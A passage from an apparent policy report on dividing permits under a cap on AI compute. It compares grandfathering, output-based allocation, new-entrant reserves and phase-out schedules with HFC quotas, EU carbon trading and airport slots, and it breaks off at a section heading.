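When the EPA wrote the rules for 2024 to 2028, it considered adding data from 2020 and 2021, but it worried, among other things, that companies had stockpiled HFCs in anticipation of the law. It kept the old period. IGas, an importer that had told the agency the old period missed recent growth in its part of the market, sued over the exclusion of 2020. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the EPA in August 2025. Judge Pan, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the pandemic had made 2020 unrepresentative and that new shares could disrupt the market. She did not rule on whether companies had stockpiled HFCs.

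The companies in the example have an incentive to stockpile. Suppose the regulator announces that next year's use will determine each company's share of the 90 permits. If A raises its use from 50 to 60 units and the others do nothing, A gets 49.1 permits, B 24.5 and C 16.4. B and C can protect their shares by doing the same. If all three raise their use by a fifth, their shares stay the same and they have wasted 20 units of compute. The outcome is worse if the regulator also sets the cap at 90% of recorded use, because the cap then rises from 90 to 108.

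Inflating a baseline would be especially easy in AI. An importer who stockpiles refrigerant has to store it, but a company with idle chips can run them on pointless work. If the baseline counted chips or contracts instead of use, it would reward companies for hoarding them.

One remedy is to use a baseline period that ended before anyone expected a cap. For AI, it should probably end before July 2026, when the employees' statement on pacing made limits a prominent issue. But old figures go out of date quickly. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, 2.2 times a year, a company's use two years ago was about a fifth of its use today, and a company that started last year has no record from that time.

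Averaging the baseline over several years reduces what a company gains by inflating its compute use in one of them. Suppose an extra unit of compute costs $2 million to rent for a year, permits are worth $1 million each, and entitlements last five years. With a one-year baseline and 90% grandfathering, the extra unit brings in 0.9 permits a year, worth $4.5 million in total, so renting it is profitable even if the company wastes it. With a three-year average, it brings in 0.3 permits a year, worth $1.5 million in total, which is less than the rent. If entitlements lasted ten years, those permits would be worth $3 million, and renting the unit would be profitable again.

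Averaging also favours companies that grew slowly. If A grew 2.2-fold a year to reach 50 units while C stayed at 20, their three-year averages are about 28 and 20, so A's entitlement falls from 2.5 times C's to 1.4 times. Averaging the three highest years, as the EPA does, protects a company that had a bad year, but it gives a single inflated year a third of the weight.

The EPA had checked its 2011–2019 data in several rounds. No regulator has comparable records of AI compute, so a baseline based on past years would have to rest on invoices, chip purchases and electricity bills. The audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would be much more accurate, but every company would know before they began what the figures might be used for. A regulator could use the old records to cap the share a company can claim based on the new disclosures.

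### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi give the most detailed proposal for dividing AI permits. They care more about making AI efficient, to help the environment and smaller companies, than about slowing research, so their cap covers only inference for consumers. Companies that use more than some threshold of computation would receive free annual permits for electric power, perhaps in units of one megawatt. They could sell the permits or save them for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for using more power than their permits allow.

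Each company's allocation would be:

A = O × B × C

Here A is the number of permits and O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi define as the number of operations the company uses. B is the benchmark, the power allowed per operation. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that runs on clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

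If the company needs E watts per operation, its permits are enough for this many operations:

F = A ÷ E

To predict what companies would do, Bornstein and Bedi assume that a model's error falls as 1/xᵏ when the company uses x operations, with k above zero. Each operation costs a. The company chooses x to get the highest value of:

u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

It keeps adding operations until the benefit of one more equals its cost. Their first theorem gives the resulting use:

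x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, the company also sells y operations' worth of permits at price b, where a negative y means that it buys. It can't use and sell more than it has, so x + y ≤ F, and it maximises:

u(x, y) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by

Leaving a permit unsold and unused earns nothing in this one-year model, so the company sells whatever it doesn't use and y = F − x. Every operation it performs now costs a in electricity and hardware, plus b because it could have sold the permit. Their second theorem follows:

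x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), and y* = F − x*

Use falls because a + b is larger than a. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, it falls from 10 to 7.07. The allocation F doesn't appear in the formula for use; it only determines how much money the company makes or spends on permits. With these numbers, a company that gets permits for more than about 8.3 operations is better off than it was without the scheme.

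Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their system "provably reduces computations", and they repeat the claim in *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

### When permits follow use

The proof treats F as a fixed number, but under the scheme's own formula F depends on O, the company's computation. Substituting one formula into the other gives:

F = O × (C × B ÷ E) = O × f

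A company thus earns a fraction f of a permit for each operation it performs. If it performs one more, it gives up a permit worth b but earns back bf, so the permit cost per operation is b(1 − f) instead of b. Use becomes:

x* = (k/(a + b(1 − f)))^(1/(k+1))

This report's own calculation keeps Bornstein and Bedi's model and their assumption of a fixed permit price, and changes only the allocation. A company that needs 11% more power per operation than the benchmark has an f of 0.9, and its use falls from 10 to 9.53. A company at the benchmark has an f of 1, and its use stays at 10. A company that needs 17% less power than the benchmark has an f of 1.2, and its use rises to 11.18 because it receives more permits for each operation than it uses. The scheme therefore encourages the most efficient companies to compute more.

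A delay between use and reward weakens the effect, because companies value a permit next year less than one today. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU bases allocations on a two-year rolling average of output. If companies discount the future at 10% a year and expect a steady permit price, use is:

| When the company earns permits for its use | f = 0.9 | f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.53 | 11.18 |
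| One year later | 9.20 | 10.49 |
| Through a two-year average | 9.06 | 10.21 |
| Five years later | 8.33 | 8.93 |
| Never (fixed allocation) | 7.07 | 7.07 |

With the two-year average, the efficient company still uses more than the 10 units it would use without the scheme. A five-year delay brings both companies below 10, but in an industry that doubles its compute every year, allocations based on five-year-old figures would be hard to defend. If companies expected the permit price to rise by 10% a year, the delay would have no effect. The EU also adjusts an allocation only when average output has changed by more than 15%. Smaller increases therefore bring no extra allocation, and a company close to the 15% threshold has a strong reason to cross it.

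In a real market, the permit price would also change. If f averaged less than 1, each year's permits would fall short of the previous year's use, and the price would rise until companies cut back. If f averaged more than 1, there would be more permits than companies needed, and the price would fall towards zero. The regulator can avoid the second outcome by scaling all allocations to a fixed total. Total use then can't exceed the cap, but permits become expensive. At f = 0.9 with no delay, the price has to be ten times as high to bring use down to 7.07.

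*Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, starts from Böhringer and Lange's result that continual updating can still give the best possible outcome under three conditions. The scheme must be closed, the number of companies must be fixed, and the allocation rule must give every company the same reward for an extra unit of use. Bornstein and Bedi's formula doesn't meet the third condition, because the reward differs with each company's efficiency.

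Tying permits to output gives companies less reason to move production abroad, as when a steelmaker gets permits for each tonne it makes. But carbon regulators measure output in tonnes of steel, while Bornstein and Bedi measure it in computing operations. A company that finds a way to answer the same question with half the operations would therefore lose half its permits. Counting answers would fix that, though companies might then break one answer into several to get more permits.

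The scheme also seems unlikely to help startups. Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to sell permits to wasteful large ones. But a company below the threshold would receive no permits to sell, and large companies aren't necessarily wasteful. Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, according to a figure Bornstein and Bedi cite.

### Whether trade undoes the first allocation

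If companies can trade permits, the first division may not affect who ends up using the compute. Economists trace this result to Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). Hahn and Stavins call it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2012).

The reasoning is the same as in Bornstein and Bedi's second theorem. A company that uses a free permit gives up the money from selling it, so it will use the permit only if the compute is worth more than the market price. In the example, the sale at $1 million left A with 40 units, B with 25, C with 17 and D with 8. If the regulator had grandfathered the permits instead, D would have bought 5 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C, and each company would have ended up with as many units as it did after the sale. With equal shares, A would have bought 17.5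 permits and B 2.5, mostly from D, to reach the same holdings.

The method does change A's finances by $45 million a year, because A pays $40 million in the sale but receives $5 million under grandfathering. Hahn and Stavins see a political advantage in the government being able to fix the cap first and then let legislators hand out permits to win support, without weakening the cap or raising the total cost.

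This works only if a company's allocation doesn't depend on what it does later, trading is cheap, and no company is large enough to move the price. The first condition rules out Bornstein and Bedi's formula. The third is already in doubt under grandfathering, because A holds half the permits.

D also has to raise $8 million before it has any revenue. An existing company gets its permits free and can borrow against them, an advantage unrelated to how well it would use the compute.

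The condition most likely to fail in AI is that companies care only about price. A power company has little reason to care which other company buys its spare carbon permits, but an AI developer may well refuse to sell to a rival that could overtake it, even at a good price. Such refusals aren't inevitable, since SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic, but a regulator should not count on trade to correct a bad first allocation.

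### Surpluses and windfalls in Europe's carbon market

The EU's emissions trading scheme shows what can happen when governments hand out nearly all permits free and on poor data. In its trial period, from 2005 to 2007, each permit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide. According to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006), governments gave out permits for 2,087.9 million tonnes for 2005 and companies emitted 2,006.6 million, leaving a surplus of 3.9%. The balance varied widely between countries. Lithuania's companies had about twice as many permits as they needed, while British companies emitted 18% more than their permits covered.

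Traders hadn't known this. When the first countries announced their emissions in late April 2006, the price of a permit fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days. A market for compute permits could have a similar shock if it opened before regulators had reliable figures on compute use.

Ellerman and Buchner point out that a surplus alone doesn't prove that governments gave out too many permits, because companies that cut their emissions in order to sell permits would also have some left over. Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation as giving out more permits than companies would have needed without the scheme, which requires an estimate of what companies would have emitted, and nobody can observe that. In a later paper, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (2008), they put the surplus for 2005 and 2006 together at about 3%.

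Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used historical industrial data to estimate what emissions would have been without the scheme. They found over-allocation of about 280 million permits over the three years. They also estimated that companies cut emissions by 247 million tonnes in some places but raised them by about 73 million in others. They suggest that uncertainty about future policy may explain the increase. Companies may have kept emissions high because they expected governments to base the next round of permits on those emissions, although the estimates can't establish motive.

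Free permits also made power companies richer. At a permit price of €20, a typical coal plant uses €17 worth of permits for each megawatt-hour. The plant could have sold those permits, so it adds their value to its price even though it paid nothing for them. When a coal plant sets the market price, customers pay up to €17 more per megawatt-hour and the plant keeps the extra money. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60 to 100% of the permit cost in 2005. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because power prices kept rising later in the year while the cost of permits was stable.

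Sijm and colleagues note that the free permits were meant to win companies' support by protecting their profits. Many plants would have broken even with far fewer permits. The EU later stopped giving most power companies free permits. Sijm and colleagues add that companies have less reason to raise prices if they expect future permits to depend on current output. Updating therefore limits windfalls by limiting price rises, but smaller price rises also weaken the cut in use.

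The same could happen with compute. Suppose AI companies passed on 60% of the permit price, the lower European figure. Under grandfathering, A uses 40 of its 45 permits and sells 5. It earns $24 million from higher prices and $5 million from the sale. It loses at most $10 million in profit on the 10 units of compute it gives up, since it would have kept them if they were worth more. A therefore gains at least $19 million from a rule meant to restrict it. With 26 free permits, it would have been no worse off than before the rule.

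AI companies might not be able to pass on as much. Electricity customers in 2005 could rarely buy from a producer outside the scheme, but AI customers may be able to switch to a foreign provider or run an open model. If the cap covered those alternatives too, A could raise its prices more easily and would get a larger windfall.

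## Making room for new entrants

Grandfathering and benchmarking both left company D with nothing, so a regulator who chooses either needs another way to let newcomers in. Suppose the cap is now 100 units, the total that A, B and C use, and the regulator holds back 5% as a new-entrant reserve. A's allocation falls from 50 units to 47.5, B's from 30 to 28.5 and C's from 20 to 19, which leaves 5 units for D.

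### Routes into a capped market

Existing holders give up permits to create a reserve. At the earlier permit price of $1 million, A gives up permits worth $2.5 million a year, B $1.5 million and C $1 million, and D receives permits worth $5 million. If newcomers ask for more than 5 units, the regulator can share the reserve equally, serve applicants in order of arrival, draw lots, rank them on merit or charge a price. Equal sharing doesn't require the regulator to judge applicants, but with twenty applicants, each gets only a quarter of a unit. A lottery gives the winners enough to use, but most applicants get nothing.

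The regulator could instead exempt small users from needing permits. No holder loses anything and nobody has to queue, but total use can exceed the cap. If 100 startups each run 0.2 units, the industry uses 120 units instead of 100, and the public bears the extra risk. The regulator could forecast exempt use and issue fewer permits to make up for it, but then the holders would lose part of their allocation. An exemption can also discourage growth if a company that crosses the threshold needs permits for all its compute. Requiring permits only for the part above the threshold avoids this.

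The EU had such an exemption in its quotas for fluorinated gases, which include HFCs. Importers of less than 100 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year needed no quota. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) proposed abolishing the exemption because an international treaty didn't allow it, and because importers had allegedly used it to cover up illegal trade. Import data from Poland suggested that very few companies depended on it. AI probably has many more small users, so abolishing an exemption would do more harm, but large users would have the same temptation to split into many small ones.

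A gentler method gives entrants priority when capacity becomes free. Existing holders keep what they have but lose some of their chance to grow. How much this helps entrants depends on how much capacity becomes free. If A, B and C together release 1 unit a year and entrants have priority for half of it, D gets half a unit a year. If the regulator raises the cap from 100 to 150, D could get up to 25 of the 50 new units.

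D could also buy permits from A, B or C, if it can raise the money and they are willing to sell. D would then bear the cost, and excess demand would raise the price of permits.

Finally, a government can buy compute and lend it to newcomers at the taxpayer's expense. When too many apply, it usually allocates the compute through a panel or a queue. Under a binding cap, however, public machines need permits too. A grant of chip-hours therefore pays D's compute bill but doesn't make room for D under the cap, unless the regulator also sets permits aside for the public machines.

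### What five units can do

Training has a minimum useful size, and a company with too few units can't make up the shortfall by using them well. Suppose a frontier training run takes 8 units and the experiments before it take another 8. D can't train a frontier model with 5 units a year. It could still adapt an open model, train a small specialised one or serve a good number of customers.

D could also aim to match the leaders' earlier models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same 16-unit project would take about 5.3 units after one year and 1.8 after two. With 5 units, D could therefore build a model about a year behind the frontier. This estimate is optimistic because leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and D would have to rediscover them.

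If the regulator splits the reserve among five entrants, each gets 1 unit and falls about two and a half years behind. That delay hardly matters to a company that adapts other people's models, but it probably keeps a company from competing at the frontier. A regulator that wants both kinds of entrant could award 4 units to one company and divide the remaining unit among many small users. But it would have to choose that company, which would invite lobbying.

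### Europe's reserve for F-gases

The EU has rationed HFCs since 2015, on a schedule that cuts the total to 21% of its starting level by 2030. The European Commission gave existing producers and importers quota equal to 89% of an amount based on their past sales. The remaining 11% formed a reserve, which the Commission divided among all companies that declared a need for quota. According to the Commission, only new entrants drew on the reserve in practice at first, but from 2018 existing holders could apply too.

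The quota was free and became valuable. Prices of the most strongly warming HFCs peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. In *Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation* (2020), the environmental group ECOS complained that thousands of companies had obtained quota simply by declaring that they intended to sell HFCs, and could then resell it at a profit.

The official figures support much of this complaint. The number of bulk importers grew more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, and the European Commission found that some owners had registered several mailbox companies to collect several shares. By 2019 each applicant's share had fallen below 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The quota system had raised HFC prices by an average of €6 per tonne, so a registration could bring in up to about €60,000 a year.

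The same trick would work on D's reserve. Suppose D and four other newcomers apply, and each would get 1 unit. If one of the others registers 15 extra companies, each of the 20 applicants gets a quarter of a unit, including D, and the owner of the 16 companies collects 4 units in total.

Dividing the reserve into such small shares also weakened supervision. Only companies that handled at least 10,000 tonnes needed independent verification of their reports, so by 2021 about 78% of quota holders were exempt. These holders accounted for only 12.6% of the reported amounts, but underreporting was harder to catch among them. An AI regulator that exempted small holders from audits would have the same problem, because the holders most likely to be shells would go unaudited.

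The EU responded in 2019 by treating companies with the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls them, as one applicant. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* gives multiple registrations by one owner as a reason for tighter control of the registry. Applications to the reserve fell over the next two years, but many quota holders still had no visible connection to the gas trade.

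The current rules are stricter. Only one company can register at each physical address, according to guidance from Croatia's environment ministry. The European Commission says applicants need at least three years' experience and must declare their needs for several years at a time instead of annually. Quota has also cost €3 per tonne since January 2026, a date given in *F-Gas Regulation*, a guide from the industry group EFCTC. If quota is still worth about €6 per tonne, that charge only halves the profit from a shell company. The experience rule is probably the better filter, but a similar rule for AI would shut out most startups in the years when they need help.

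The Commission also considered ending applications to the reserve, which would have stopped the abuse completely. It rejected the idea because shutting out newcomers was unacceptable "even for a declining and strongly regulated market".

### The American set-aside

The United States opened its HFC programme to newcomers once. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) set up tradable allowances as part of an 85% cut by 2036. According to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022*, the agency set aside allowances for new market entrants, small importers and certain specialised users it had identified late before dividing the rest by past use.

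The EPA had to distribute the set-aside by 31 March 2022. Any leftover allowances went to companies in the main pool in proportion to the allowances they already had, according to AHRI's *EPA HFC Allocation Rule* (2023), a trade association's summary. This keeps leftovers from going unused, but existing holders gain whenever newcomers fail to qualify. They would therefore have an interest in strict eligibility rules, whether or not those rules made applicants more honest.

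The EPA moved the successful entrants into the main pool for 2024 to 2028, according to ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule*. The other holders had to have produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022. A company that wants to start importing in 2026 therefore has to buy allowances from an existing holder. Under the original rules, the seller also had to give up an extra 5% of the amount transferred, so selling 5 permits to D would use up 5.25.

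A single application round gives shell companies less time to multiply than Europe's annual rounds did, but it is hard on anyone who misses it. Williams (2024) was still contesting allocations in a court filing more than two years after the set-aside closed. The court had already held that it couldn't hear his earlier challenge because he had brought it more than 60 days after the EPA turned him down.

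The EPA also had later chances to admit newcomers. It revoked about 1.07 million tonnes' worth of allowances for 2026 and divided them among existing holders by market share, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Caps HFCs for 2026 to Save the Planet, Business as Usual*, a secondary summary of the agency's notice. So the largest companies received the most. If an AI regulator revoked permits from a company that broke the rules, it could put them in the entrants' reserve instead, without taking any from companies that had complied.

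### Half of a very small pool at airports

An airport slot is the right to land or take off at a given time. European airlines keep the slots they used in the previous year, and the rest go into a pool from which newcomers have first call on half. The European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012) measured the results at eleven airports, mostly between 2005 and 2010:

| Airport | Entrants' share of pool slots | Entrants' share of all slots |
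|---|---|---|
| London Heathrow | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Paris Orly | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| London Gatwick | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| Frankfurt | 25.7% | 2.0% |

At Heathrow the rule worked almost exactly as intended, but less than 1% of slots passed through the pool, so newcomers received almost none. A compute regulator that relied only on released capacity could expect a similar result if the cap stayed fixed and existing holders kept renewing their allocations.

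The few slots that reached newcomers sometimes brought competition. In 2006 the Brazilian airline TAM used some to start a daily flight between Heathrow and São Paulo, competing with British Airways, and it was still flying the route years later. But its flights had to leave Brazil around midnight because the only available slots at Heathrow were after the morning peak.

At Gatwick and Frankfurt, coordinators turned down many new entrants even though entrants had received far less than half the pool. Some wanted times that were already full. Others needed a complete set of slots, such as an airline that planned three daily flights but could get only the afternoon ones. AI developers have a similar problem. D might have no powered building for its chips, like the startup Arcee, or it might get chips in small groups at sites too far apart for one training run.

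At Paris Orly, many small carriers shared the pool. Between 2002 and 2010, easyJet, which was trying to challenge Air France, received only 14% of the available slots, while carriers that later went out of business received 29%. The average carrier other than easyJet and Air France got enough for 2.2 flights a day. These figures include all pool slots, not only those that went to newcomers, and an airline's later failure doesn't prove that the coordinator chose badly. But Air France and its subsidiaries still held about half of Orly's slots in 2010, and carriers with two flights a day were unlikely to reduce that share.

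In *Practices and Recommendations related to New Entrants* (2021), ACI EUROPE doubts that the rule did much for competition. It notes that newcomers used their slots less fully than other airlines and often returned them after one or a few seasons. Low-cost carriers mostly grew by flying from secondary airports and buying slots. ACI EUROPE represents airports, which gain from having more airlines to choose from, but its account is consistent with the Commission's figures.

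### Who counts as an entrant, and for how long

Airline groups found a loophole similar to the mailbox company. The rule treated each holder of an operating licence as a separate airline, so a small subsidiary could qualify as a new entrant even if its sister companies held many slots. After two years, it could transfer its new slots to them. A temporary rule during the pandemic closed this loophole by excluding any airline whose corporate group held more than 10% of the airport's slots on the day in question.

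For AI, the regulator should count all the compute under common control, including that of parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. Looking for a beneficial owner works well when one person is behind sixteen mailbox companies, but less well when the company is a subsidiary of a listed company that none of its thousands of shareholders controls. In that case the regulator has to look at the parent company.

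Minority stakes are harder to judge, because a rule that barred every startup with money from a big technology company would exclude many real competitors. Amazon and Google, for example, are both large investors in Anthropic. A more workable test might be whether the investor can appoint the management, direct the research or take the compute for itself. The last criterion matters most, because if an entrant has promised its capacity to A, A effectively holds the entrant's permits.

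The applicant should also have a use for the compute. It could show technical staff, a research plan or customers, and pay a deposit that it gets back after running the work. For the first few years it should not be able to sell the permits. Airlines accept a two-year ban on transferring airport slots they receive as new entrants, and the European Commission proposed to stop newcomers from letting equipment importers use their F-gas quota. Such a ban removes the quick profit from setting up a shell company, but it also leaves unused capacity with startups that change their plans, so the regulator needs a way to take it back.

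Entrant status has to end at some point, and the simplest rule is a date. Britain treats a company that first sold HFCs there in 2023 or later as a new entrant, according to the Environment Agency's *Applying for quota to produce or import F gas* (2026). New entrants apply for quota every year, while established holders receive theirs based on market share, which the agency recalculates every three years. Companies can plan around a date, but it applies whether or not they have grown strong enough to do without help.

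A size limit does take account of this, but regulators can easily set it too low. Europe's airport rule denied entrant status to airlines with more than 5% of an airport's slots, so an airline with 6% got no help against one with more than half. With 5 units against A's 47.5, D would start at that limit. A 10% limit would let D double its share and still count as an entrant.

When D stops being an entrant, the regulator can give it a normal entitlement based on its recorded use and refill the reserve. Suppose the regulator refills it every three years by taking another 5% from everyone. In the second round, A would fall to 45.1 units, B to 27.1, C to 18.1 and D to 4.8, with 5 units free for the next newcomer. A reserve lets newcomers in, but it replaces the old allocation very slowly. At this rate, A's entitlement would take about 40 years to halve, and even with Europe's 11% it would take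 about 18.

### Publicly funded compute

Europe's largest public offer to AI startups comes from EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories, which combine these machines with technical support. Startups and small companies can use the factories free of charge for research and innovation.

Under the rules EuroHPC introduced in 2025, applicants choose among three sizes of grant. Beginners can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced users up to 50,000, both after a fairly quick check. Experts assess projects that need more in greater depth, judging their quality and likely impact. Small grants are therefore easy to obtain, and the experts spend their time on the applications that would use the most capacity.

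Fifty thousand GPU-hours is about 69 chips running for a month, which is useful for adapting a model or testing a product. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take roughly 17 million hours on H100s, more than 300 times the middle grant, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Public compute grants of this size can help a newcomer get far enough for investors to take it seriously, but they are too small to train a frontier model.

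The US National AI Research Resource mainly serves researchers and teachers. During its pilot, the National Science Foundation accepted applications from American universities, non-profits and public agencies, and from small companies with federal research grants. Reviewers considered whether the project suited the programme and whether the applicant needed the resources and could use them. Successful applicants received time on a government supercomputer or credit with a cloud company, in amounts that varied by project and machine. The first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects.

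Much of the pilot's capacity came from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The programme was meant to widen access, but it depended on firms that had little reason to fund their own competitors. In 2023 a federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, which is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

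### The objection that limits protect incumbents

Many critics of AI regulation think the leading companies want rules to keep rivals out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the people or the incumbent. In October that year David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

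People in the industry have made the same charge. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Meta was releasing open models at the time and stood to lose from such rules, so both sides had a commercial interest.

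Amodei replied to Sacks that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should need no licences or audits. These are good answers for a disclosure law or a capability threshold, but under a grandfathered cap, a startup could be exempt from the paperwork while its largest competitors held all the permits.

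A company may also profit from a rule that is needed anyway. In the EU's consultations on F-gases, large producers and importers supported the strictest package of measures against illegal trade, including mandatory certification for importers and records of every later sale. The companies that would have borne the burden were less enthusiastic. The large producers would presumably have welcomed fewer small rivals, but the mailbox companies did exist, and the Commission could see them in its own registry. A company's gain from a rule is therefore a reason for regulators to look hard at the rule's details, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists.

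Several of those details would determine how much a compute cap favoured incumbents. Free permits for past use favour them, and so do fixed costs. If an audited compute disclosure cost $2 million a year, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic but would take a tenth of a startup's $20 million compute budget. The regulator could pay for small companies' audits, which would also avoid Europe's mistake of leaving most holders unchecked. Existing holders shouldn't sit on the panel that decides which newcomers qualify, even though they know the technology best.

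When a cap is meant to control the pace of AI development, lenient rules for newcomers can undermine it. If the largest developers may use only 20% of their compute for capabilities research and startups may use all of theirs, A has a reason to fund a nominally independent startup and send its researchers there. With 5 units, that startup could do half as much capabilities research as A could with its 50. The ownership test would then have to protect the limit as well as the reserve. A regulator could rely less on this test if it exempted startups from permits and paperwork but not from the safety tests that apply to a given level of capability.

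## Phasing out existing entitlements

A reserve replaces old entitlements only slowly, so a regulator who wants a new division sooner has to reduce them directly. Suppose A has 50 of the 100 units under the cap, B has 30, C has 20 and D has none. The regulator wants A to have 35, B to have 25, and C and D to have 20 each.

### Four schedules

The regulator can blend the old division with the new one. In year t, each company's share is:

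share(t) = (1 − w) × old share + w × new share

The weight w rises from 0 to 1. With five equal yearly steps, it reaches 0.6 after three years. A then has 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 35 = 41 units, B has 27, C still has 20 and D has 12. The total stays at 100 because the old and new allocations each add up to 100. The same formula could move capacity between countries.

A regulator can start yearly cuts before it knows the final division. If every old entitlement shrinks by 20% a year, the 100 units fall to 80, then 64, then 51.2. That frees 48.8 units in three years, which the regulator can sell, add to the entrants' reserve or divide by a rule it chooses later. But each cut is smaller than the last, and almost 11 units of the old entitlements remain after ten years, so a regulator that wants to eliminate them has to add an end date.

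Old entitlements can also expire all at once after a period of notice. Two years' notice is exactly as generous to A as the five-step blend, although it looks harsher. In the first four years of the blend, A has 12, 9, 6 and 3 units more than its final 35, a total of 30. With two years' notice, it has 15 more in each of the two years, which also totals 30. However, two years' notice lets D reach 16 units, the amount a frontier project takes in the earlier example, in the third year instead of the fourth.

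Finally, the regulator can leave the old entitlements unchanged and apply the new rule only to growth. If the cap doubles every year, it reaches 800 units after three years, and the original 100 units are 12.5% of the total. The regulator divides the other 700 units according to the new shares, which gives A another 245 and D 140. A then has 295 units, almost six times as many as at the start, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 36.9%.

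The table gives A's and D's percentage shares of the cap, assuming the regulator divides all freed or new units according to the new shares.

| Schedule | A, year 1 | A, year 3 | A, year 5 | D, year 1 | D, year 3 | D, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal steps | 47 | 41 | 35 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 20% yearly cut | 47 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 4 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Expiry after two years | 50 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
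| Growth only, cap doubling yearly | 42.5 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

### When growth does the work

When the cap grows quickly, the growth rule brings D in sooner than the blend does, and A never loses the permit for a chip it already runs. A still gives something up, since half of 800 units would have been 400. But a company will probably fight harder to keep capacity it already uses than to get capacity it only expected.

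This method suits compute because manufacturers make more and faster chips every year. If the cap grew 2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's stock of compute, the old entitlements would be 9.4% of the total after three years. The supply of fish and radio spectrum can't grow this fast, because a healthy fish stock yields a limited catch and nobody can manufacture more frequencies, although better equipment can fit more traffic into them. If the total grew 3% a year, the old entitlements would still be 92% of it after three years and would take more than 23 years to fall to half.

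This route doesn't work under a flat cap, because the old entitlements remain 100% of the total and D gets nothing. If the regulator lowered the cap to offset better algorithms, from 100 units to 33 in the first year of the earlier example, the frozen entitlements would be three times the cap. So the regulators who most want to slow AI can't rely on growth to change the division. The rule also gives A and D a common interest in a looser cap, because both get more permits when it rises.

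The old entitlements have to be fixed amounts rather than percentages, because a company entitled to 50% of the cap would receive half of any growth in the cap. They also have to be measured in operations or H100-equivalents. A company entitled to a fixed number of chips could replace each old chip with a faster one, so the computing power it was entitled to would keep growing even though its entitlement was frozen.

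### How long the schedule should last

Existing holders want time to recover what they spent on chips and contracts. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing quickly, while Meta used five and a half years. Rising rents for H100s suggest that chips can stay useful for at least that long in a shortage. Large contracts run for a similar time, such as OpenAI's first contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, signed in March 2025 for five years.

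Newcomers need less time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years or less, though a grid connection can take longer. If D is to have 12 units in the third year, it may have to order the data centre in the first, so it needs to know the whole schedule from the start.

A regulator might try to avoid waste by letting entitlements shrink only as the old chips wear out. In a fast-growing industry, the phase-out would take nearly the whole life of the newest chips. Suppose chips last five years and a company's stock of chips has been growing 2.2-fold a year. More than half of the stock is then under a year old, and only about 2% will reach the end of its life in the next year. Entitlements tied to these chips would fall by 8% in two years and 44% in four, and would disappear in the fifth. Companies would also have a reason to leave old,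 power-hungry chips plugged in to keep their entitlements.

But a company that loses permits can lease out its chips instead of scrapping them. When A goes from 50 units to 35, D has permits but may have no chips, so A can lease its spare chips to D, as SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Unless the cap itself falls, the total amount of computing stays the same and no chip has to stand idle. This makes a full five-year schedule hard to justify as protection for investment. That justification is stronger where a company has signed a long lease that it can't pass on.

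A long schedule also has a drawback particular to AI. If the five steps began in 2027, D would get its full share only in 2031. Many supporters of pacing expect the most dangerous period to come sooner than that, and A would still have most of its old share during it. A schedule of two or three years seems better, with a longer phase-out for leases that a company signed before the announcement and can't transfer. If later leases also qualified, companies could sign longer ones to get a longer phase-out.

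### What holders do before the deadline

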